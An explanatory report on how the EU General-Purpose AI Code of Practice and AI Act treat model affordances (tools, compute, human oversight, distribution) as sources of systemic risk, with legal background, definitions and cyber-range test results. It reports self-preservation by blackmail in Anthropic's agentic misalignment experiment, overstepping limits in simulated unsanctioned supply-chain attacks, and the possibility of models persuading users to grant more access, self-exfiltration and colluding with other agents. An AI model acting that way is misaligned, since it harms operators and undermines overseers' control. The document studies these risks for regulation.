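# Model affordances as a source of systemic risk in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

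## What does EU law ask of the most capable AI models, and what is the Code of Practice?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of rules meant to help companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. One of its three chapters, Safety and Security, concerns only the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to look for sources of large-scale risk in their models, including the models' "affordances". These are roughly what the setup around a model lets it do, such as running code, making payments or working without a person's approval. Often another company, rather than the developer, chooses the tools and permissions when it builds the model into a product, but the Code binds only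 the developer.

The developer's obligations in that situation depend first on the AI Act and on the distinction between a model and the product around it.

### Models, AI systems and three roles

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021 as a law about uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier uses. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. The law therefore regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities.

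The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. An AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that open an EU law and guide its interpretation. *Recital 97*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces online, describes models as essential components of AI systems but not systems on their own. They need further parts, such as a user interface.

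Autonomy appears only in the definition of a system, but the Code asks developers to consider how independently a *model* acts. This is one reason the distinction between systems and models matters so much for affordances.

Three roles follow from the distinction:

- The model provider develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. It may charge for the model or give it away, and it may have its headquarters anywhere in the world.
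- The downstream provider builds a model into an AI system and offers that system.
- The deployer uses an AI system in its own work. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the example of a shop that runs AI cameras to read customers' expressions and show them matching advertisements.

For example, a travel agency uses a booking assistant that a software firm built on another company's model. The software firm gave the assistant access to email and a payment card, and the agency later turned off the step in which an employee confirms each purchase. The software firm is the downstream provider and the agency is the deployer. The company that trained the model did not decide to give the assistant a card or to remove the confirmation step.

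One company can hold two of these roles. OpenAI, for instance, offers ChatGPT as a product and develops the models inside it. Under Recital 97, a developer that builds its own model into its own system counts as having placed the model on the market, so it has the duties for both models and systems. Under the same recital, the rules for models continue to apply after integration.

A company that modifies someone else's model rarely becomes a model provider itself. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for model providers, this happens only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) takes far less. The guidelines do not bind the courts, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission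 bases its enforcement on them.

In the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, *Article 53* requires model providers to give downstream providers, the companies that build on their models, documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations. According to the Commission's FAQ, this documentation covers acceptable use policies and the tools needed for integration.

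### When a model counts as posing systemic risk

Providers of most general-purpose models only have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities" that has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of companies from the model's developer to the final user.

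A model can enter this class in two ways. The law presumes high-impact capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that figure if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific advisers.

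A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The extra duties apply from the moment the model reaches the threshold, even while the Commission considers this argument. If the Commission agrees, they end when it informs the provider.

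The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties. In a statement published with the chapter and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned of estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months and noted that the Commission had not committed to an update. The European Commission's fact page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

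The presumption depends only on training compute. A model's affordances, such as whether it answers questions in a text box or operates a company's bank account, don't affect whether the presumption applies. They do affect what the provider has to examine afterwards.

### Four duties, and the words "including their sources"

Article 55(1), in the wording of the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, contains four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

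- (a) evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level;
- (c) keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities. The AI Office is the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models;
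- (d) protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Point (b) requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, "including their sources", that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. The Code's whole treatment of affordances depends on that wording.

Because the Act refers to the sources of systemic risk, a provider assessing the risk of a large-scale attack on computer networks has to examine what could cause the attack and whether it can address each factor. Without that reference, the provider might only estimate how likely the attack is. The Act does not define a source, but the Code provides a list that includes what a model can do, what it tends to do, and its affordances.

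The word "use" extends the duty to risks that arise after release. The provider controls development and release, but people mostly use the model inside an AI system, which another company may have designed. A provider that assessed only the bare model on its own servers would miss the risks of that use.

However, the Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. If the travel agency's assistant books four hundred wrong flights because nobody confirms its purchases, the fault lies in a careless setup, and a much weaker model could have done the same, so it is hard to call that a systemic risk. But if an assistant can find and exploit unknown software flaws, giving it an internet connection and letting it act without supervision makes a frontier capability more dangerous. The connection then looks like a source of systemic risk in the ordinary sense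 of "source". The Act gives little guidance on cases between these two.

Under the "Principle of Contextual Risk Assessment and Mitigation" in the chapter's recitals, signatories recognise that the chapter is relevant for providers of models, not for AI systems. But they also recognise that, as far as they can reasonably foresee such things, their assessment should consider how a system around the model is designed, which other programs it may become part of, and how much computing power it will have while running. The drafters' separate statement asks the Commission to make clear that the systemic-risk duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

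### What a signature is worth

According to the World Internet Conference (2025), thirteen independent experts drafted the Code over nine months, with several rounds of comment from companies, civil society and other specialists. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter sets out one way of meeting Article 55.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have confirmed the Code as an adequate means of demonstrating compliance. But under Article 55(2), only a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities start from the assumption that the company complies. The European Parliament's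 note points out that the Code brings no such presumption, and that as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. A signatory can therefore use the Code as evidence of compliance, but signing it does not settle the question.

In return, signatories mostly get easier supervision. In a second *General FAQ*, on signing the Code, the European Commission commits to focusing its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. Providers that have not signed must show compliance by other adequate means, such as a gap analysis comparing their own measures with the Code's, and they may face more requests for information and model access. The Code's list of risk sources is therefore likely to be a standard of comparison even for companies that rejected it. Signatories may withdraw at any time. They may also leave out a chapter, but they then lose its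 benefit. The AI Office is to review the text at least every two years and would invite signatories to sign any new version.

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) had reported a higher number at the start. Many of the smaller signatories do not train models near the frontier, so the Safety and Security chapter has little practical effect on them. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only that chapter.

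Meta announced before the first list of signatories appeared that it would not sign, and it has not signed since. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the September list does not include them either. Any of these companies that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market must still meet all four duties in Article 55, including the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks and their sources.

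### The chapter's cycle

The chapter consists of numbered Commitments, most of them divided into Measures. A signatory starts by writing a Framework, which sets out how it assesses and limits systemic risk in general. In the Framework, the company defines its own systemic risk tiers in advance and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. The Framework must be final at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

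For each model, the signatory then goes through the process in Measure 1.2:

1. Identify the systemic risks that stem from the model (Commitment 2).
2. Analyse each of them (Commitment 3).
3. Decide whether they are acceptable (Measure 4.1).
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again from step 1 (Measure 4.2).
5. Report the measures and results to the AI Office (Commitment 7).

Signatories complete this process at least once before release, and again when certain changes occur. They may reuse earlier assessments that still fit. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at "trigger points", and they monitor the model after release. Much depends on the signatory's judgement, since it sets the risk tiers, picks the trigger points and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office receives the Framework and the reports, which puts outside pressure on the signatory.

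### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It told signatories that it would assume good faith during that first year and would not treat incomplete implementation as a breach. The AI Office can now request information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require corrective measures (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Fines go up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Refusing an information request is itself grounds for a fine, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

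Supervision of AI systems, by contrast, is split between the AI Office and national authorities. For the Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency rules, the AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and national authorities handle most of the others, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). ChatGPT would come under the AI Office for both sets of rules. For the booking assistant, the AI Office would supervise the model's developer, and a national authority would supervise the software firm that gave the model a payment card. Downstream providers can use a dedicated channel to complain to the AI Office about the companies whose models they use.

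Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer. Their providers must comply by 2 August 2027.

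## What is an affordance, and does changing it change the risk a model poses?

The Code does not define the word "affordance", which psychologists were using decades before anyone applied it to AI.

### From seats and stairs to internet access

The American psychologist James Gibson coined the noun "affordance" from the verb "to afford". In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, he defined the affordances of an environment as "what it offers the animal", for good or ill. A flat, level, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but knee height depends on the person, so a parent's seat may be something for a toddler to climb. An affordance, in Gibson's phrase, "points both ways", to the environment and to the animal, so measuring it requires examining both.

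Gibson also observed that people alter their surroundings to change what those surroundings afford, for example by cutting stairs into a steep slope. A software firm makes a similar change to a model's surroundings when it connects the model to a web browser.

In 1988 the designer Donald Norman narrowed the term to the actions that a user can readily perceive, which is why people now describe a button as having "good affordance". AI researchers have stayed closer to Gibson's original meaning, since a model with an unguarded password in its files poses a risk whether or not anyone has noticed the password.

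*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, published in 2023 by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, starts with an AI system's effects on the world and works backwards to their causes. The nearest cause is the system's behaviour, which results from its capabilities, its propensities and its "available affordances", defined as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world that are available to a system". The paper's standard example is internet access.

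They then split capability into three kinds according to how it relates to affordances:

- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any imaginable set of affordances. A chatbot saved in cold storage still has the absolute capability to chat, although nobody can reach it.
- Contextual capabilities are what the system could do right now, with the affordances it has. A system that knows how to browse the web but has no connection lacks the contextual capability to browse.
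- Reachable capabilities also include what the system could do with affordances it could obtain from its present position. GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but with a browser it could find a calculator.

On this account, extra affordances expand a system's contextual and reachable capabilities but leave its absolute capabilities unchanged. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* says more briefly that affordances define which capabilities a system has the opportunity to express in its current situation.

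Affordances include more than tools. Sharkey and colleagues name four things that determine a system's affordances. The first is how widely it is distributed, meaning how many people it interacts with and how deeply others have built it into their own software. The second is the interfaces and scaffolding around it. Scaffolding is software that lets a model work in steps, call tools and keep notes. The third is training on live data, because a model that learns by interacting with real people already affects the world. The fourth is guardrails, such as a filter on outputs or a rule that a person must approve each payment, which reduce the affordances.

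For Gibson, a ledge that is too high for a child does not afford sitting to that child. Sharkey and colleagues instead treat affordances as independent of absolute capabilities, so internet access counts as an affordance even for a system that uses it badly. They noted that the systems of 2023 were too unreliable to make full use of scaffolding. An assessor who uses the word in their sense therefore needs to know both what the setup offers and how well the model can exploit it.

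In practice, affordances and capabilities also cannot always be separated, as Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge. When engineers connect a tool, they usually add instructions for using it, and a language model can learn new skills from instructions. Manuals for hacking software, placed in a model's standing instructions or in a database it can search, may give it abilities that its training did not. Sharkey and colleagues therefore class scaffolding programs as changes in affordances, but the prompts that go with them as changes in absolute capability, even though the model's weights (the numbers set by training) stay the same. They analyze the whole system, which includes those prompts and databases.

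Writers use these terms differently. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) adopts Apollo's definition and adds that affordances determine how close a system can get to the limit of its capabilities. It treats permissions separately, as a way to narrow an affordance the system needs. For example, an agent that needs access to a customer database might be allowed only to read it. By contrast, *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which proposes a framework for governing AI agents, uses "affordances" for an agent's components and design, and lists executing code as a capability. Two companies could therefore classify the ability to run code differently and each cite a published source. The Code is closer to Apollo because it includes access to tools among its affordances.

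### One model in three setups

Suppose that a company trains one model and that people use it in three ways.

The model's weights are identical in all three setups. In setup A, the model answers questions in a chat window on the provider's own website. Even this setup includes more than the model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) describes ChatGPT as a model working together with a content filter. In setup B, the provider offers its own agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps. The agent can read and send the user's email, browse the web and pay with the user's card. In setup C, an engineering firm builds the model into an agent for a water utility and connects it to the industrial controls, the computers that open valves and set pump speeds.

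| | A: chat window | B: provider's own agent | C: another company's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assembled it | Model provider | Model provider | Downstream provider |
| What the output reaches | A reader's screen | Email, websites, a payment card | Pumps and valves |
| Who can stop a mistake | The reader, each time | The user, if there is a confirmation step | An operator, if the firm or the utility requires approval |
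| What a wrong answer turns into | Bad advice | A wrong payment or message | A change in water pressure |

A capability is something the model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition by which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Suppose the model can work out from a pump's manual which setting raises the pressure. By that definition, it has this capability in all three setups. In setup A it can tell a person the setting, but it can apply the setting itself only in setup C.

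A propensity is what the model tends to do among the things it can do. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of chatbots that can produce offensive text but usually refuse to. People can get round the refusal with carefully worded requests, which shows that the chatbots have the capability. In September 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A tendency to overstep instructions may produce only a dubious suggestion in setup A, but it could lead to an unapproved purchase in setup B and an overridden safety limit in setup C.

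The three setups in the table differ in their affordances. Setups B and C also show the difference between contextual and reachable capabilities. The agent at the water utility can do serious damage immediately, but only through the controls it has. The agent with a browser and a card does little harm at first, but it can acquire more affordances, since a card can pay for online services and extra computing power. Even the model in the chat window might gain affordances. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable system with only a text terminal might persuade the people using it to give it more access, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* asks developers to allow for the same possibility.

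Providers can test capabilities across setups more easily than propensities. A single successful demonstration in any setting proves that a capability exists. To establish a propensity, testers need a representative sample of the settings in which the model will work, which Sharkey and colleagues consider much harder because there are so many settings. The provider may never have sampled the water utility setting. The engineering firm also writes its own standing instructions for the model, which can change the model's tendencies as well as its tasks.

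### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a setup can matter when the weights do not change. In this example, a task has ten steps that must all go right, and the model has an 80 percent chance of success at each one. Its chance of completing the task is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent.

Now the engineers add a tool that checks each step and lets the model retry once if the step failed. A step then fails only if both tries fail, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. The chance of completing a step rises to 96 percent, and the chance of completing the task rises to 66 percent.

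Alternatively, the engineers add no tool but pay for ten independent attempts at the whole task, where one success is enough. Each attempt fails with a probability of about 89 percent, so all ten fail about 32 percent of the time, and the chance of at least one success is 68 percent. The larger computing budget raises the chance of success about as much as a better tool does.

The same additions do different amounts for weaker and stronger models:

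| Chance of success per step | One attempt | One attempt with the tool | Ten attempts without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 6% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% | 66% | 68% |
| 95% | 60% | 98% | 99.99% |

For the weakest model, neither addition makes success likely. The model in the middle row goes from usually failing to usually succeeding. As with Gibson's seat, the value of the tool depends on the model that uses it, so a provider cannot work out a tool's effect once and apply the result to every later model.

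The calculation assumes that failures are independent, and they often aren't. If the model fails at step seven because it lacks some knowledge, it will probably fail there every time. In the extreme case, where the model always succeeds at 11 percent of tasks and always fails at the rest, ten attempts achieve no more than one. Real tasks lie somewhere between this extreme and full independence, so the figures for ten attempts are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

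It also assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. That may be true for someone searching for a software flaw on their own computer, but a failed intrusion can alert a network's defenders. In setup C, the failures themselves may be the danger, because ten attempts with an 11 percent chance of success each would send about nine failed sequences of commands to real pumps. The checking tool would prevent many accidents at the utility but make a deliberate attack with the same model more likely to succeed. Whether an affordance adds to risk therefore depends on which risk the provider is assessing.

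### What the experiments show

The closest real counterpart to the worked example comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, according to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. At that success rate, a tester who made only one attempt would have had a 70 percent chance of recording a failure.

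AISI also varied the same model's computing budget, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The model got further with more tokens, and the improvement had not levelled off at 100 million, the largest budget tested. This experiment changes one affordance and keeps the model and the network the same, so it is good evidence that the setup affects the outcome, at least for long technical tasks. The budget is also cheap to raise. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a run of 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

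AISI's tests on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, varied the model instead. The institute spent five months building the range with a security firm and left no deliberate way in, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. All three models faced the same network, so the difference in success came from the models, and affordances that were enough for the Astra models were not enough for GPT-5.6 Sol.

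The test conditions limit what this result implies for products. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards and that the results do not reflect performance in public use. The network had no active defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Each of these conditions is an affordance in Apollo's sense, and each made the attack easier. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the three models only with safeguards off, so it cannot show how much the safeguards would have helped.

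Comparing the two ranges gives a little more evidence that the target matters. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy. The networks differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause, but stronger security controls are an obvious candidate. The choices of whoever runs the network, such as a utility in setup C, also affect what a model can do there.

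Evidence from ordinary business use is more anecdotal. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts Anthropic's experiments with an agent that ran an office vending machine. In the first trial, in 2025, the agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and ended the month at a loss. Anthropic then used improved models and better oversight tools, including a second agent acting as chief executive, and the business did much better in the company's offices. But at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

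The model and its tools were the same in both offices, but the people were different, and they could easily manipulate the agent's decisions. This supports the view that tests in one place may not predict behaviour in another, although it is a single case and nobody controlled for what people in each office asked the agent to do. The earlier improvement in Anthropic's own offices is even harder to interpret because the company changed the models and the oversight at the same time.

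In an experiment published in June 2025 as "agentic misalignment", Anthropic put models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company, and some resorted to blackmail when they faced being replaced. Every model had the same access, so the differences between them reflect propensity, not affordances. Anthropic did not test how the rate of blackmail would change if the models could only read email, or if a person had to approve each message. A model unable to send messages presumably could not have carried out the threat, but that follows from the design of the software and needs no experiment.

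Some effects of access are obvious, since a model with no connection to a pump cannot switch it off. Experiments are needed to find out how much a given tool, budget or approval step changes the chance of serious harm. AISI's token comparison measured this for one affordance and one type of task. The evidence above includes no comparable measurement for payments, industrial controls or approval steps.

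### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model, because harm depends on context that the model often lacks. The same persuasive email may be marketing or part of a fraud. A model that refused to write any such email would frustrate honest users, while one that wrote them all would help some criminals. On this view, many defences are better placed downstream, for example in the filters that scan incoming mail for malicious links.

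The three setups fit this argument. The instruction "raise the pressure by a fifth" is only a line of text in setup A, but it could burst a pipe in setup C. No one could tell whether it could do so by examining the sentence or the weights that produced it.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, makes a version of the argument for regulators. It argues that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware, so their capabilities and risks come partly from the scaffolding and the computing power that runs them. It concludes that laws should not target individual models. It does not recommend regulating uses instead, since it considers such rules often more burdensome and cites the AI Act as an example. Gardhouse and colleagues go further and doubt that rules built around discrete models or systems can deal with risks that arise when agents work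 in real settings.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a formal argument for the same conclusion. It starts from a common way of mapping what a system can do, in which each capability is a point and an arrow from one point to another means that the first capability is enough by itself to obtain the second. Such a map cannot show that a capability requires two others at once. In setup B, the agent can pay a fraudulent invoice because it can both read email and make payments, and neither ability is enough alone. An assessor who used such a map to check each component separately would find no path to the fraud. One could add an artificial point for having both abilities, but somebody would have to think of the combination first. The paper proves that maps of this kind can lead an assessor to wrongly judge a system safe, but it does not show how often dangerous combinations occur in practice.

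A serious objection is that some dangerous abilities come with the weights in any setup. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon needs no browser, card or connection to a laboratory, because the person reading the answer does the physical work. Sharkey and colleagues count a monitor, and the people looking at it, among a system's interfaces. On this view, Setup A has a considerable affordance that a provider would miss if it considered only software tools.

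The reply is stronger when other people can obtain the weights. In setups A and B, the provider can filter requests, suspend accounts and limit spending. If the provider publishes the weights, or a thief copies them, whoever holds the copy chooses the tools, budget and instructions, and can remove the safeguards. This is a realistic possibility. In 2025, models with published weights were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models in AISI's cyber tests. In 2026, the institute found a smaller gap, about four months overall and seven on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder. AISI said it might have slightly underestimated the open models because it had not tuned its tests to them.

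Zero Energy also supports the reply, because GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its successors on the same network, which would not have happened if only the setup mattered. A model that fails even with generous tools, no safeguards and a large budget is probably safe for that task in more restricted setups too. This is the reasoning behind testing a model at its strongest before release, which the Code requires.

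Even so, tests of behaviour can show that a system has a capability but cannot conclusively show that it lacks one, as Sharkey and colleagues point out. A downstream provider may also supply knowledge the model lacks. The engineering firm in setup C could load the utility's entire technical documentation into a database for the agent, giving it information about the pumps that the model's developer never included in its tests and perhaps never had.

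Narayanan and Kapoor's case is most convincing for outputs that are harmless in most hands, and the reply to it for outputs that are dangerous in almost any. The Code's four specified risks, which every signatory must assess, fall at different points between these two extremes. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, much of the risk may already exist when a model can only chat, and connecting it to water pumps adds little. Loss of control depends heavily on affordances, because a model that can only answer questions has few ways to act against its operators' wishes. Cyber offence depends on both capabilities and affordances, as the ranges show.

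The risk of harmful manipulation depends on how many people the model talks to, which Sharkey and colleagues also count as an affordance. The agent at the water utility may talk to a dozen operators, while the chat window may reach millions of people. For this risk, the chat window could be the most dangerous of the three setups, even though it has no tools.

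## Which affordances does the Code list, and where did the list come from?

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists possible sources of systemic risk under three headings: 14 model capabilities (Appendix 1.3.1), 10 propensities (Appendix 1.3.2), and 13 "model affordances and other systemic risk sources" (Appendix 1.3.3). Signatories use all three lists when they identify a model's risks.

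### The thirteen items

Two of the 13 items concern what the model is connected to. Item 1 is access to tools, computing power or physical systems, including critical infrastructure. Browsers, payment cards and programs that run code are all tools, and the Code also counts other AI models and systems as tools. With extra computing power, a model that needs a week to search a company's software for flaws might need only an hour, which leaves the company less time to notice the search. The pump controls at a water utility are an example of a physical system. Item 12 is interaction with other AI models or systems. If two companies let their purchasing agents negotiate with each other, the agents might settle on prices that neither company would have accepted.

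Three items concern how the model runs. Item 2, scalability, means processing large volumes of data, answering quickly or running many copies in parallel. A fraudster running ten thousand copies of a model can hold ten thousand conversations at once. Item 4 is the level of human oversight, which fell at the travel agency when somebody turned off the confirmation step. Item 11 is a lack of appropriate explainability or transparency. An employee who approves an agent's payments can't check much if the agent gives no reasons, or gives reasons that don't match how it reached its decision.

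Item 3 is the provider's release and distribution strategy. A provider may publish the weights, limit access to a few selected customers, or sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The provider can close an API customer's account, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Items 5, 6 and 7 concern protection:

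- Vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails. For example, someone retrains a published model until it stops refusing dangerous requests.
- Vulnerability to exfiltration, which means that the model leaks or a thief copies it. The glossary's definition also covers a model that transfers its own weights out of secure storage.
- Lack of appropriate infrastructure security, such as a shared password on the servers that run the model. An intruder could use it to change the model's standing instructions without copying anything.

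Item 8 is the number of business users and end-users, including people who use an AI system built on the model. A model with a single business customer could have millions of end-users if that customer installs it on every phone it sells.

The last three items describe the world around the model. Item 9 is the offence-defence balance, including the number, capability and motivation of malicious actors. A model that finds software flaws helps a hospital's technicians as well as criminals who want to attack it, and the outcome depends partly on how fast the hospital installs updates. Item 10 is the vulnerability of the social or ecological environment that the model might affect. For example, false rumours before an election do more damage where few independent news outlets can correct them. Item 13 is inappropriate use, meaning use for applications that don't match the model's capabilities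 or propensities, such as a clinic taking dosing advice from a model that tends to invent references.

The provider decides how to release its model and secure its own servers. Downstream providers and deployers often decide on tools and oversight, and nobody in the value chain controls attackers' motives. Signatories still have to consider all of these factors, because the list covers possible sources of risk regardless of who caused it.

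### A heading without a definition

Appendix 1.3.3 lists 13 items without marking which are affordances and which are "other systemic risk sources". Its opening words describe the whole list as covering model configurations, model properties and the context in which the provider offers the model on the market. The drafters did not assign the items to these categories either, though access to tools sounds like a configuration, poor explainability like a property and the offence-defence balance like context.

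The Code's glossary has no entry for "affordance", although it uses the word in its definitions of "model elicitation" and "similar model". It defines a "systemic risk source" broadly, as any factor that might give rise to systemic risk, alone or together with others. Gipiškis and colleagues note that some writers reserve "risk source" for the fundamental and structural causes of an unwanted event. Under the Code, a contributing factor is enough.

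Apollo Research defines affordances as the resources and opportunities a system has for influencing the world. Of the items on the Code's list, tools, computing power, physical systems, other AI models and the absence of a human check all fit this definition easily. So do release strategy and user numbers, because Sharkey and colleagues say a system's distribution helps determine its affordances. Weak server security is harder to place, because it is a weakness in the provider's defences if a thief exploits it, but an affordance in Apollo's sense if a model could copy itself out through the same gap. Explainability and inappropriate use do not fit well.

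Wording elsewhere in the Code suggests a narrower meaning. Measure 1.2 lists user access, computing power at the time of use and affordances as separate examples of what can define the trigger points for lighter tests, although Appendix 1.3.3 puts computing power in the same item as tools. Appendix 2, on comparing a model with an earlier safe one, lists affordances and safety mitigations separately, while Sharkey and colleagues treat guardrails as one of the things that determine affordances. The clearest evidence is in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published four months before the final text. It required assessments at suitable milestones during training, and one example was just before a developer gives a model "more affordances such as network, internet, or hardware access". The drafters removed those examples from the final text.

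Together these passages suggest that the drafters mostly had connections and permissions in mind when they wrote "affordances" by itself. But the passages only give examples, and examples in a list may overlap. A signatory could cite the 13 items to support a wider meaning or Measure 1.2 to support a narrower one.

Whether an item is called an affordance makes little difference when identifying risks, because all 13 items count as possible sources of risk. It matters in provisions that use the word "affordances" alone, and in those that mention capabilities and propensities but not affordances.

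### Entries that appear on two lists

Several subjects appear both as something the model can do or tends to do and as something its surroundings allow:

| Capability or propensity | Entry in Appendix 1.3.3 | Example in which only the first is present |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to use tools, including "computer use" | Access to tools | A model that can operate a browser runs in a plain chat window |
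| Capability to operate autonomously | Level of human oversight, for example the degree of model autonomy | A model that can work alone for a day must ask for approval every ten minutes |
| Capability to control physical systems | Access to physical systems | A model that can regulate pumps has no connection to any |
| Tendency to "collude" or conflict with other AI | Interactions with other AI models or systems | A model that would collude never meets another agent |

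The reverse combination can also be dangerous. A model with poor tool skills and full access to the pumps is unlikely to carry out a planned attack, but it might well cause an accident.

"Capabilities to use tools" covers interaction with hardware or software outside the model. Training largely determines this ability, and testers can measure it by connecting the model to tools in a laboratory. Somebody with the right password can change a model's access to tools in minutes, and the only way to know what access it has is to look at how the product works. The Code's definition of "model" fits this distinction between ability and access, since the glossary treats versions with access to different tools as versions of the same model.

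Autonomy is more confusing because the word appears on both lists. In Appendix 1.3.1 it is a capability, such as being able to finish a long task without help. In Appendix 1.3.3, the "degree of model autonomy" is an example of the level of human oversight, so it describes how much people let the model do. In the cyber tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's long unaided runs showed the capability, and the testers set the level of oversight by choosing not to step in. A company could add an approval step so that the model can't act alone, but the model would still have the capability.

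Listing both capabilities and affordances reminds assessors that a model's danger depends on more than its skill. But if a signatory assigns capabilities to its testing team and affordances to its product team, each team may assume the other is covering autonomy.

### Is the list a minimum?

The list in Appendix 1.3.3 appears to be more than a set of suggestions, although the first sentence of Appendix 1.3 calls the entries "non-exhaustive, potential" sources of systemic risk. The list opens with "include", and the glossary defines "including" as introducing a set that is open to further items and is also "the minimum required by the term referred to".

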